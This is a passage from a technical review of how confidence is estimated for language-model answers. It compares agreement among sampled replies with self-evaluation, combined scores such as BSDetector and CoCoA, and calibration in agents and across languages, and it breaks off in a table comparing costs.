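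If a document fully supports an unchanged answer, the factor is 0.20. If the answer has changed and the document supports neither the old answer nor the new one, the factor is 1.20. This correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA.

The correction still assumes that the document is true. In the moons example, the old article supports "Jupiter" and contradicts the model's original answer, "Saturn". The factor is 0.30, so the correction would make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

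Comparing a model's answer with the one it gives without documents can catch some of these errors, but it also rejects many answers drawn from correct passages. Setiawan had the models decline whenever the two answers conflicted, unless the answer without documents was missing or had low confidence. The share of questions they answered from misleading passages fell from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the share they answered from correct passages also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%. Documents are most useful when they correct the answer a model would give without them, and this rule rejects many of those corrections.

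A less strict version used an entailment classifier to check whether any passage contradicted the model's original answer. This version answered 14.0% of the questions that came with misleading passages and 54.7% of those that came with correct ones.

Training can also help a model account for the quality of its evidence. Liu and colleagues used about 2,000 examples to train models to judge each passage, and then whether the passages conflict, before stating their confidence. If the passages conflict or none is useful, the model should rely on its own knowledge. Across the four models, this lowered the average ECE from 0.405 to 0.296 and raised the average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73. Training on the same answers and confidence scores without the written judgments left the ECE at 0.406.

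A separate model can judge the passages instead. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) trained a small network to predict how useful each passage would be to a particular model. They defined usefulness as the average of two scores, one for whether the model answered correctly from the passage and one for how well the passage supported its answer. Asked who sings a duet with Reba McEntire, Gemma 2 9B correctly named Linda Davis when given one passage but named Trisha Yearwood when given another.

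The confidence score for the whole answer is the highest predicted usefulness of any passage. Across six datasets, this method matched or beat sampling methods that use more compute, but it had to be trained separately for each model and dataset. One convincing false passage could also make the system too confident, because only the highest score counts.

None of these methods can establish that a passage is true using only the passage and the model's own knowledge. Setiawan suggests checking whether several passages agree or running a second, independent search. For example, a system could give each of ten samples a different passage. If eight samples named Saturn, the score of 0.8 would reflect agreement among the sources as well as within the model. The score would still be too high if several of those sources had copied the same mistake.

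## Factoid questions compared with open-ended tasks

The better way to get a confidence score may depend on what the model is writing. Correct answers to a factoid question should contain the same facts, but two good explanations of why the sky is blue may have few sentences in common. Huang and colleagues compared pairwise self-consistency with continuous self-evaluation on factoid questions from ASQA and QAMPARI and on two open-ended tasks, writing simple explanations for ELI5 and summarizing news articles from CNN/DailyMail.

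### The main comparison

The table gives averages over the team's five models. Higher is better for correlation and selective F1, and lower is better for ECE-M.

| Dataset | Correlation: agreement | Correlation: self-evaluation | ECE-M: agreement | ECE-M: self-evaluation | Selective F1: agreement | Selective F1: self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 0.468 | 0.163 | 0.183 | 0.290 | 0.616 | 0.585 |
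| QAMPARI | 0.391 | 0.219 | 0.262 | 0.428 | 0.440 | 0.334 |
| ELI5 | 0.249 | 0.269 | 0.249 | 0.312 | 0.462 | 0.482 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.155 | 0.192 | 0.645 | 0.152 | 0.900 | 0.920 |

Agreement did better on every measure for both factoid datasets. The two methods nearly tied on ELI5, with self-evaluation slightly ahead on two measures and agreement ahead on ECE-M. Self-evaluation did better on all three measures for the summaries, but only the difference in ECE-M was large.

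Self-evaluation's leads in correlation of 0.020 on ELI5 and 0.037 on the summaries could easily be due to chance. For one model, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.04 with 500 questions and about 0.1 with the 100 summaries, and averaging five models reduces these errors only somewhat. Agreement's leads of 0.305 and 0.172 on the factoid datasets are much too large to attribute to chance.

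Agreement's correlation varied by model, from 0.305 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.582 for Vicuna 13B on ASQA, and from 0.171 for Llama 2 70B to 0.495 for Vicuna on QAMPARI. Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have harmed the calibration of the models other than Vicuna. This fits the earlier evidence on reward training, but the five models differ in many other ways.

### Is agreement on facts easier to measure?

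Huang and colleagues think agreement worked better on factoid questions because it is easier to measure there. Software can check whether two lists name the same cities, but it is less clear what makes two explanations agree.

They used a different similarity measure for each dataset, which could have produced the pattern by itself. Another version of their method used word overlap on every dataset, which helps rule this out. Its correlations were 0.271 on ASQA, 0.386 on QAMPARI, 0.167 on ELI5 and 0.088 on the summaries. Agreement still had higher correlations than self-evaluation on the two factoid datasets and lower ones on the other two.

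The method of comparing answers affected the size of the differences. Replacing word overlap with a comparison of factual claims raised the correlation on ASQA from 0.271 to 0.468. On ELI5, asking GPT-3.5-turbo to compare whole answers raised the correlation from 0.167 to 0.249. Better ways of comparing answers may therefore make agreement more useful on open-ended tasks.

Later studies also found that the choice of measure affects the results. Bouchard and colleagues scored biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash in several ways from the same samples. When they checked each claim against the samples and averaged the results, the score correlated at 0.73 with the share of claims that were right. Comparing whole biographies by the similarity of their words gave 0.59, and semantic entropy gave 0.47. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large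 Language Models*, found that entailment classifiers generally worked better than measures of broad similarity on short answers, which can be similar overall but give different dates.

But self-evaluation's correlation rose from 0.163 on ASQA to 0.269 on ELI5, so measurement can't be the whole explanation. One possible reason for the rise is that the ELI5 grading criteria reward clarity as well as accuracy. A model can judge whether an explanation is clear by reading it, without the factual knowledge it needs to judge an ASQA answer.

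The model and the grader may also share biases. Huang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers when grading. If the other models do too, their grades would predict GPT-4's even where length is unrelated to quality. The team also based the self-evaluation prompt on GPT-4's grading prompt, which should bring the two sets of grades closer. But they did the same on ASQA, where self-evaluation still did clearly worse.

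On QAMPARI, the scoring favored agreement instead, because both agreement and the mark were computed by matching names in lists. A simpler form of self-evaluation, which asked the model only whether its answer was true, had a slightly better ECE-M than agreement (0.252 versus 0.262). But its correlation was just 0.168, so agreement still ranked the answers much better.

Human raters agreed with one another less on ELI5 than on ASQA. Less reliable ratings tend to lower the correlation for any confidence score, which may partly explain why the agreement score's correlation fell from 0.468 to 0.249. They wouldn't explain why self-evaluation's correlation improved.

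### Why self-evaluation won on the summaries

Self-evaluation's large lead in ECE-M on the summaries is weak evidence that it can judge them. Most of the summaries earned 4 out of 5, or 0.8, and the exact-wording baseline described earlier gives a rough estimate of the share. If a share p of the summaries earned 0.8, the baseline's error at that level is about p, and its ECE-M is about p². Its ECE-M was 0.772, so p was about 0.88.

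A model that gave every summary a 4 would have an error of 0.12 at that level and an ECE-M of about 0.11. This is better than self-evaluation's 0.152, even though identical grades can't distinguish good summaries from bad ones. Accepting every summary would also give a selective F1 of at least about 0.93, higher than either method achieved.

Agreement had the opposite problem, because few of its confidence scores were at the 0.8 level. This may be partly because sentence-by-sentence matching can only give a three-sentence summary a score of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and none of these rounds to 0.8. Two good summaries may also include different details from the same article.

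Graded examples could correct this mismatch. If summaries with a similarity of 0.6 usually earn a grade of 0.8, the software can learn to convert one number to the other. *PIE* (2025) describes a baseline of this kind for free-form text. A regression model uses stated confidence or agreement to predict the task's quality score and a range for the likely error. This would put both methods on the same scale, but it wouldn't help much if the original scores contained little information about quality.

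### Sending difficult questions to a stronger model

In the routing test described earlier, Huang and colleagues used confidence to decide which questions Llama 2 13B should pass to GPT-4. They tried this only on ASQA and QAMPARI, so the test can't show which method would work better on open-ended tasks.

Pairwise agreement generally gave the best results, followed by the two forms of self-evaluation, which performed about equally well. A simpler agreement score, based on average word overlap, did about as badly as choosing questions at random (averaged over ten runs).

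The poor result for average overlap is surprising because its correlation on ASQA, 0.271, was higher than self-evaluation's. The method probably did poorly because it puts all its confidence on one correctness level. If an answer's average overlap is 0.5, the method assigns zero confidence to the answer being at least 0.8 correct. An answer with an overlap of 0.3 also gets zero, so the system has no basis for choosing which of the two to send to GPT-4. Ranking answers by their average overlap would have preserved the difference between them.

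### Long factual answers from newer models

Agreement's advantage on long factual answers has also appeared in newer models, including all five in Bouchard and colleagues' biography test.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested two models on both short and long answers, which makes their results useful for comparing the two. The table shows how well each method scored whole answers on TriviaQA and individual claims in biographies of 183 people.

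| Model and task | Agreement AUROC | P(True) AUROC | Agreement ECE | P(True) ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.236 | 0.240 |
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 0.771 | 0.625 | 0.162 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.713 | 0.702 | 0.303 | 0.300 |
| Gemma 3 4B, biographies | 0.787 | 0.683 | 0.197 | 0.527 |

The methods were fairly close on TriviaQA, but agreement was clearly better on biographies. The gap widened for Qwen because P(True) became much worse at ranking, and for Gemma mostly because agreement became better.

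P(True) was also almost useless for comparing whole biographies. The correlation between its average over a biography's claims and the share of those claims that were correct was 0.073 for Qwen and −0.081 for Gemma. For agreement, the correlations were 0.468 and 0.629. Agreement can therefore work well even on long answers if they consist of facts that software can compare one by one.

The evidence on calibration is less consistent. Yuan and colleagues also tested models on ASQA, using three of the same models as Huang and colleagues. For Llama 2 13B, their measure of calibration error, F-ECE, was 0.310 with agreement and 0.240 with stated confidence. The methods were nearly equal for Vicuna 13B, at 0.247 and 0.254, and agreement was slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo, at 0.157 and 0.179.

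These results make agreement's lower ECE-M less convincing as a general result, but they don't contradict its better ranking on ASQA, because Yuan and colleagues measured only calibration. However, the two teams used different forms of self-evaluation and measured agreement differently, and F-ECE has the weaknesses described earlier.

Stated confidence may be improving on biographies. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. On the 88 claims they could check, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.884, much higher than in Bouchard and colleagues' test. But only five of those claims were false, and their average confidence was 0.830, compared with 0.919 for the true ones. The team didn't measure agreement on these claims, so the test can't show whether self-evaluation now works as well as self-consistency.

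### Summaries and creative writing

An earlier study gives more reason to doubt that self-evaluation is good at judging summaries. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 on 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 Reddit posts to summarize from TL;DR. The model wrote four responses to each. The team asked it whether a response was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the confidence score, much like P(True).

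This score had an AUROC of 0.738 on TruthfulQA but only 0.523 on the summaries. Also showing the model its other summaries raised the AUROC on summaries to 0.552, the best result of any method tested. Self-evaluation was more useful for choosing among summaries of the same post. In one version, the model compared its four summaries and picked the best, and its choice was good 70.2% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the summary with the highest probability. Self-evaluation may be able to identify the better of a model's summaries without showing whether any of them is good.

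Unreliable grading explains some of the weak result. A separate model graded the summaries, and it predicted human ratings correctly only 71% of the time. If its errors were random and half the summaries were good, even a perfect confidence score would have an AUROC of only about 0.71. Self-evaluation's AUROC was still much closer to 0.5 than to 0.71. Grading was more reliable for TruthfulQA, at 90% to 95% accuracy.

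Ren and colleagues compared self-evaluation with the probability of the text, not with agreement among samples, so their study doesn't show which of the two main methods is better. It does show that self-evaluation's success on TruthfulQA depends on the model. With GPT-3, the same form of self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than chance.

Confidence scores are harder to test on creative writing because readers often disagree about what is good. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people rated each of 100 pieces. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, their agreement was 0.232 for craft and 0.036 for originality. A confidence score can't reliably predict one reader's opinion if other readers would often disagree.

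Averaging several ratings gives a more stable target. In the same study, automated scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.624 for craft and 0.437 for originality. A useful test of confidence in creative writing could therefore ask a model to predict the spread of readers' ratings. Huang and colleagues' method allows such a test.

Agreement is a questionable sign of quality in creative writing. A model that writes nearly the same story ten times would get a high agreement score, but readers might find the story unoriginal. Agreement has a similar problem with advice, since several different suggestions may suit the same person. None of these studies directly compares agreement with self-evaluation on creative writing or advice, and Meyer and colleagues list both kinds of task as outside the scope of their work.

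### Short factual answers

Short factual questions are easier to mark, but the results vary more between studies. In 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have one indisputable answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used it to compare a model's stated confidence with how often it repeated its most common answer. They tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and a smaller version of each. To measure repetition, they asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1.

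Accuracy rose with both the models' stated confidence and the frequency of an answer, but stated confidence was consistently too high. Frequency was closer to accuracy for o1-preview, where the two were roughly equal. The smaller models were less well calibrated by both measures.

Frequency may look better calibrated here than it was. The software counted two answers as the same only if their text matched, and about a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, which a model can write in several formats. Counting the same date in different formats as different answers would lower the frequency and could hide overconfidence. The study also showed calibration only in graphs and didn't report an AUROC, so we can't tell from it which signal ranked answers better.

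The choice of questions made overconfidence more likely. The writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong, which excluded many questions that the models could answer easily. In the main test, o1-preview declined to answer 9.2% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that reasoning may help a model recognize when it doesn't know something.

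In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's later SimpleQA results, described above, agreement also outperformed P(True) on both ranking and calibration. Their software grouped answers by meaning, so the advantage didn't depend on matching exact text.

Stated confidence can still be too high in newer models. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used SimpleQA's confidence prompt on models from several families and found that they consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. When a model said it didn't know, its confidence was almost always near zero, so the score added little information beyond that statement. The paper used models' responses when building its question set, which may have made confident errors more common than in ordinary use.

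Other tests show clear improvement. Wang and Zhang asked four models to reason and then state their confidence on 500 questions from each of several datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini answered 62% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.118, while DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 56% correctly and had an ECE of 0.318. The difference in accuracy is too small to explain the gap in ECE, so GPT-5-mini must have been less overconfident.

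Wang and Zhang also got better results when they asked for several possible answers, with probabilities that added up to 100% and an option for "none of the above". Averaged over four models and three datasets, this lowered the ECE from 0.235 to 0.141 and raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.771. A comparison that uses only the simplest form of self-evaluation may therefore underestimate it. None of the 24 methods they tested was consistently best.

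Meyer and colleagues found the clearest advantage for self-evaluation. In their test of 99 TriviaQA questions, described earlier, these were the results for the two methods:

| Model | Agreement AUROC | Stated confidence AUROC | Agreement ECE | Stated confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.790 | 0.937 | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.765 | 0.956 | 0.064 | 0.029 |

The size of this advantage is very uncertain because there were so few samples and errors. Automatic matching counted 14 errors for DeepSeek and 12 for Sonnet on the original 100 questions, but four of those DeepSeek answers and three of the Sonnet answers were correct. The team also removed one disputed question that both models had been marked wrong on.

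The confidence scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the team reworded the request for P(True) but kept the answers the same, the scores changed by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8. A user who sets a cutoff with one prompt should keep using that prompt.

Question difficulty may help explain why agreement did better on SimpleQA while stated confidence did better in this test. When a model doesn't know an obscure fact, it may guess differently each time, which lowers agreement. On easier trivia, more of the remaining errors may be misconceptions that the model repeats. The studies also used different models, prompts and numbers of samples, which could also explain the difference. Testing the effect of difficulty would require giving the same current model both easy and hard questions, with enough samples to measure agreement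 reliably.

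## Reasoning problems and scores that combine both methods

Ding's comparison on 50 GPQA questions was too small to show whether agreement or self-evaluation works better on reasoning problems. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* reports a much larger test of three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The test used 17 sets of questions: three in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects (STEM), and six in a humanities group that includes law and business.

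The team drew ten replies to each question, each with an answer and a stated confidence. They then repeatedly picked one, two, five or eight of the ten at random and scored the majority answer in three ways. The agreement score was the share of picked replies that gave the majority answer, and the stated confidence score was the average confidence stated in those majority replies. The combined score was the average of the two. The table gives the average AUROC.

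| Score | Replies | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Equal mix | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Equal mix | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, combining both scores with two replies ranked answers better than either score alone did with eight. Stated confidence did better than agreement on average, but not on every task. With eight replies, agreement did better on AIME (0.900 against 0.817) and law (0.668 against 0.594), and slightly better on physics and engineering.

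The result for law is solid because it covers 1,101 questions and varied little between draws. AIME had only 60 problems, and the prompt, which told the models to reflect on their certainty as they worked, may have made stated confidence perform worse there. In a separate comparison of prompts, simply asking for a confidence score raised the average AUROC in mathematics from 0.694 to 0.732, and the paper reports a substantial improvement on AIME.

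Agreement seems to be a less efficient source of confidence scores when a model reasons at length. The team ran one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, with high and low reasoning effort and compared the scores at equal numbers of tokens. Agreement among a few long replies ranked answers much worse than agreement among many short ones, while stated confidence still ranked them well with long reasoning. A second reply may add less information when the model has already considered and rejected several answers in the first.

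### What a second reply adds

With two replies, agreement is 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't. Suppose the two replies match for 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has higher agreement 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5), and the two tie 50% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5). Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.70, close to the actual result in mathematics.

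Stated confidence can break those ties. If it ranks the right answer higher in 75% of them, the AUROC rises to 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.83. This probably also explains why the exact weights hardly mattered, since even a small weight on stated confidence is enough to break a tie. Across the full range of weights, nearly every mixture did about equally well, with a clear drop only when one score had no weight.

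A mismatch is informative because at least one of the two answers must be wrong. The software then picks one at random, so its pick is right at most half the time on average.

### Why averaging can correct errors

Averaging also helps when the two scores go wrong on different questions. Here is a small example with two right answers and two wrong ones:

| Answer | Correct? | Agreement | Stated confidence | Average |
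|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.775 |
| B | Yes | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| C | No | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| D | No | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Agreement wrongly ranks C above A, and stated confidence wrongly ranks D above B. Each score gets three of the four pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.75. The average gets all four right because each score corrects the other's mistake.

Averaging the two scores can't correct a mistake that they share. If a model repeats a misconception in every reply and states 95% confidence each time, its consistency score is 1 and the average is 0.975. Averaging also doesn't remove shared overconfidence. If both scores average 0.9 on questions where the model is right 70% of the time, any weighted average of them will also average 0.9.

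The results for reasoning models fit this account. The rank correlation between agreement and stated confidence was lowest in mathematics, where mixing the two scores helped most. As the number of replies increased, the correlation rose and the benefit of mixing shrank. The difference between subjects might be due to the models' reinforcement learning, which focused largely on mathematics, but the team didn't test that.

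### Formulas for combined scores

The equal mix is a special case of a weighted average:

combined confidence = w × agreement + (1 − w) × self-evaluation

An early version is BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, designed for models that return only text. The model first answers at a temperature of 0. It then gives five more replies at a temperature of 1, with a prompt that asks for its reasoning. The software compares each reply with the original answer:

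match = 0.8 × (entailment classifier's score) + 0.2 × (1 if the answers are identical, otherwise 0)

The classifier gives a high score when the two answers don't contradict each other. The identical-answer term is there because classifiers can be unreliable on single words. The agreement score, O, is the average match.

For self-evaluation, the model answers two follow-up questions about whether its original answer is correct. "Correct" counts as 1, "I am not sure" as 0.5 and "Incorrect" as 0, and the average is S. Chen and Mueller used these options because asking for a number from 0 to 100 nearly always produced one above 90. The final score is:

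C = 0.7 × O + 0.3 × S

If four of the five replies match "Saturn" completely, one doesn't match at all, and the model answers "Correct" and "I am not sure", the score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.785. The paper advises a larger first weight for models that are better at judging themselves, but in this formula that gives self-evaluation less influence.

BSDetector had a higher AUROC than the competing methods on math, commonsense and trivia questions with two older OpenAI models. But the competing agreement score lacked BSDetector's reasoning prompt and check for identical answers in addition to its self-evaluation, so not all of the improvement over that score came from combining agreement with self-evaluation.

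Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiplied two measures of uncertainty instead:

uncertainty = −ln p × (1 − average similarity)

Here p is the model's probability for the exact wording of its answer, and the average similarity compares that answer with other sampled answers. If p is 0.5 and the average similarity is 0.8, the uncertainty is −ln(0.5) × (1 − 0.8), or about 0.14. Other versions adjust the first factor for answer length. CoCoA doesn't use self-evaluation, because p measures how likely the model was to write the answer, not the model's own estimate of whether the answer is correct.

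Multiplication has a drawback when the model repeats an error. If every sample matches the answer, the second factor is zero, so the uncertainty is also zero, however low p is. With a weighted average, a low p would still raise the uncertainty.

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on three pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improved as the system rejected the most uncertain ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than random rejection and 1 is perfect. The table compares length-adjusted token probability alone with the version of CoCoA that uses it.

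| Model | Questions: alone | Questions: CoCoA | Translation: alone | Translation: CoCoA | Summaries: alone | Summaries: CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.532 | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.458 | 0.450 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.686 | 0.745 | 0.365 | 0.372 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.627 | 0.647 | 0.589 | 0.648 | 0.275 | 0.310 |

Including agreement helped in eight of nine cases, though the gains on questions were modest. Multiplying the two uncertainties also worked better than adding them. This may be because −ln p has no upper limit, while the agreement term can't exceed 1, so a long answer's −ln p can far outweigh it in a sum.

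### When mixing fails

When Huang and colleagues combined agreement with self-evaluation on ASQA, the correlation with the marks rose but selective F1 did not. This can happen because ranking the accepted answers better can raise the correlation without changing selective F1.

Combining signals can also do harm when one of them is bad. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) sampled 128 replies from the small model Qwen3-1.7B to each of 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They split the replies into groups of eight and scored each group's majority answer.

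| Score | AUROC | Accuracy of the top-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the group, from entropy | 0.705 | 58.8% |
| Product of P(True) and the entropy-based score | 0.649 | 54.9% |
| P(True), averaged over eight | 0.614 | 51.4% |
| P(True), single | 0.472 | 32.1% |

Overall, 35.4% of the answers were right, so the quarter with the highest P(True) from a single judgement was slightly less accurate than a random selection. Agreement was a useful score, and multiplying it by P(True) made it worse. Averaging eight judgements brought P(True) above chance, which suggests that much of the problem was noise, but the average still did worse than agreement.

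Sakai and colleagues attribute the failure to the particular model and settings. The model was very small, and they sampled from it at a temperature of 1.5, by which point some models in the earlier temperature sweep had begun to produce invalid outputs. They describe the product as similar to CoCoA, but CoCoA uses token probability where they used P(True), so this result isn't a test of CoCoA. A user can avoid the problem by measuring each signal's AUROC on marked answers before combining the signals.

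### Four methods on one small model

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence, the probability of the answer's exact wording, agreement among samples, and CoCoA. It tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and on SQuAD, TriviaQA and GSM8K, with about 500 questions in most tests. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

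| Dataset | Stated, one reply | Stated, five replies | Agreement, five replies | Answer probability | CoCoA, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.183, 0.646 | 0.168, 0.636 | – | 0.203, 0.673 | 0.160, 0.687 |
| SQuAD | 0.124, 0.573 | 0.113, 0.746 | 0.149, 0.758 | 0.122, 0.836 | 0.062, 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.309, 0.700 | 0.233, 0.690 | 0.134, 0.793 | 0.147, 0.841 | 0.167, 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.335, 0.548 | 0.145, 0.736 | – | 0.104, 0.838 | 0.081, 0.786 |

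CoCoA had the lowest ECE in the table on three of the four datasets. On GSM8K, adding agreement to the answer probability improved calibration but made the score worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

The ECE figures for CoCoA and answer probability warrant some caution. Neither score naturally runs from 0 to 1, so the team rescaled them using the lowest and nearly the highest uncertainty in each test set. An answer's confidence therefore depends on which other questions are in the set. The methods also didn't all score the same replies. On TriviaQA, about 50% of the replies scored by stated confidence were correct, compared with 61% of those scored by CoCoA.

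The five-reply version of stated confidence is a combined score. It adds up the confidences of the replies that gave the majority answer and divides by the total for all five. If the stated confidence is the same in every reply, the score equals the majority share. If all five replies agree, the score is 1, even if the stated confidence in each is only 30%. On GSM8K, this method lowered average confidence from 98.8% to 47.0%, while the majority answer was right 78.1% of the time. The scores went from overconfident to underconfident, although they ranked answers much better.

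CoCoA's scores were still useful for selective answering. Accepting only answers with a score above 0.8 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 68.0% to 89.2%, but the system then answered only 39% of the problems.

### What happens when the prompt changes

A score that ranks answers well under one prompt can change when the prompt is reworded. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models, including GPT-4o, with questions from four factual datasets. They compared token probability, a rescaled version of it, stated confidence, P(True), and a separate model trained to predict correctness. They used seven versions of the request for a score to test stated confidence, and ten versions of the instructions for answering the question to test the other methods.

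P(True) had the highest average AUROC but was among the methods most affected by rewording. For one GPT-4o answer, it ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 across the prompts, while stated confidence on the same question ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Stated confidence was the least robust method across all the models, although the comparison isn't quite even because its prompts varied in a different way, with some asking for a number and others for a phrase such as "Almost certain".

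The rescaled probability and the trained model were steadier, but partly because their scores barely changed with the answer, even when its meaning changed. Only P(True) and plain token probability did better than random scores on a measure of how much confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes.

A simulation in the paper shows why AUROC can miss this weakness. Each question has a difficulty drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the chance of a right answer is 1 minus the difficulty. A score equal to this chance, regardless of which answer the model gives, has an AUROC of 0.83 and almost perfect calibration. It can identify hard questions, but it can't help a user choose between two answers to the same question because both get the same score.

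Xia and colleagues left out agreement because their measures already require several replies, so their test can't show whether agreement is steadier than self-evaluation. A combined score should be less sensitive to the wording of the request for confidence than self-evaluation alone, because only its self-evaluation part depends on that wording. If that part changes by 0.2, an equally weighted average changes by 0.1 and BSDetector's score by 0.06.

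### Agents that work in many steps

An agent is a system in which a model takes a series of actions, such as searching for documents or using tools. It needs to estimate its chance of success while it can still change course or ask for help. Lin and colleagues asked agents for this estimate at every step and compared the estimates with predictions based only on how many steps the agent had taken.

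They tested a search agent on 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps per question, and two agents on ALFWorld, a simulated household where tasks can take up to 50 steps. The scores cover every step of every run.

| Model and task | Runs | AUROC: stated | AUROC: step count | ECE: stated | ECE: step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
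| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

The step count does well on ALFWorld because successful runs tend to finish early, while failing ones continue until they run out of steps. On HotpotQA, most runs had exactly three steps, so the count contained little information. Neither difference between the methods on that benchmark was statistically clear. When Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence ranked the runs better than the step count, whose AUROC was 0.495. But Gemini, the stronger model, was more overconfident than Qwen, with an ECE of 0.248.

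Stated confidence was too high late in the run for all four combinations of model and task. For Qwen on ALFWorld, it averaged 12 points below the success rate in the first ten steps and 42 points above it in the last ten. Llama's confidence was 30 points too high early and 83 points too high late. Llama's average estimate must therefore have risen from about 60% to over 80%, even though the runs still going were increasingly likely to fail. This helps explain an AUROC far below 0.5.

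Rescaling couldn't fix this. After Lin and colleagues adjusted Llama's scores to match its success rate, the ECE fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498, about chance. The adjusted scores were nearly constant, like Model A's in the earlier example.

The agents also stated their confidence in each action. Their first mistake came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and their average confidence in the mistaken action was still around 85%. They undid the damage in about 60% of the affected runs but completed the task in only 8% to 10%, apparently because they had used up too many steps.

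Multiplying the confidences of all the actions so far gives another estimate of success. Its AUROC on ALFWorld was 0.732 for Qwen and 0.662 for Llama, much better than asking the model directly. But the product shrinks with every step, so ten actions at 90% confidence each give only 35%. It also treats errors as independent, when they tend to occur together. In Qwen's runs, multiplying the observed rates of correct steps predicts that 49% of runs would reach step 20 without a mistake, whereas 62% did.

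Lin and colleagues didn't test agreement, which would require running the agent several times. That takes a lot of compute over 50 steps and may be impossible if the agent's actions have lasting effects. Sampling several possible next actions would take less compute, but two different actions can both lead to success, just as a question can have two right answers.

### Differences between languages

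Most of these tests were in English. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 open models in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language.

The probability of the chosen option's letter was the best-calibrated score on average, followed by agreement among ten samples, hedges such as "possibly", and stated percentages. To turn hedges into numbers, the team had native speakers mark the lowest and highest chance that each of 560 answers seemed to express. The team then matched each new hedge to the most similar hedges in those answers.

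For reasoning models, by contrast, stated confidence beat agreement on average. The two studies measured different things, since the reasoning study measured only ranking. Terranova and colleagues also told the models to answer without an explanation, which may have put stated confidence at a disadvantage.

Models were best calibrated in English, although the difference from French wasn't statistically significant. Lower accuracy in other languages explained only part of the gap. Token probability and agreement varied less between languages than hedges and stated percentages did, so using a cutoff chosen in English for other languages is probably riskiest with scores the model writes out.

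Instruction tuning generally made token probability and agreement better at ranking answers but less well calibrated. It improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages.

Token probability's lead also depended on lettered options. When five of the models answered without them, its ECE was worse than that of hedges (0.537 compared with 0.490). Neither score was much use for finding errors, with AUROCs of 0.554 for token probability and 0.564 for hedges.

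### Comparing costs

The next table compares the costs for a reasoning model, assuming that a full reply takes 10,000 tokens and a short judgement takes 100.

| Score | Model calls | Tokens generated |
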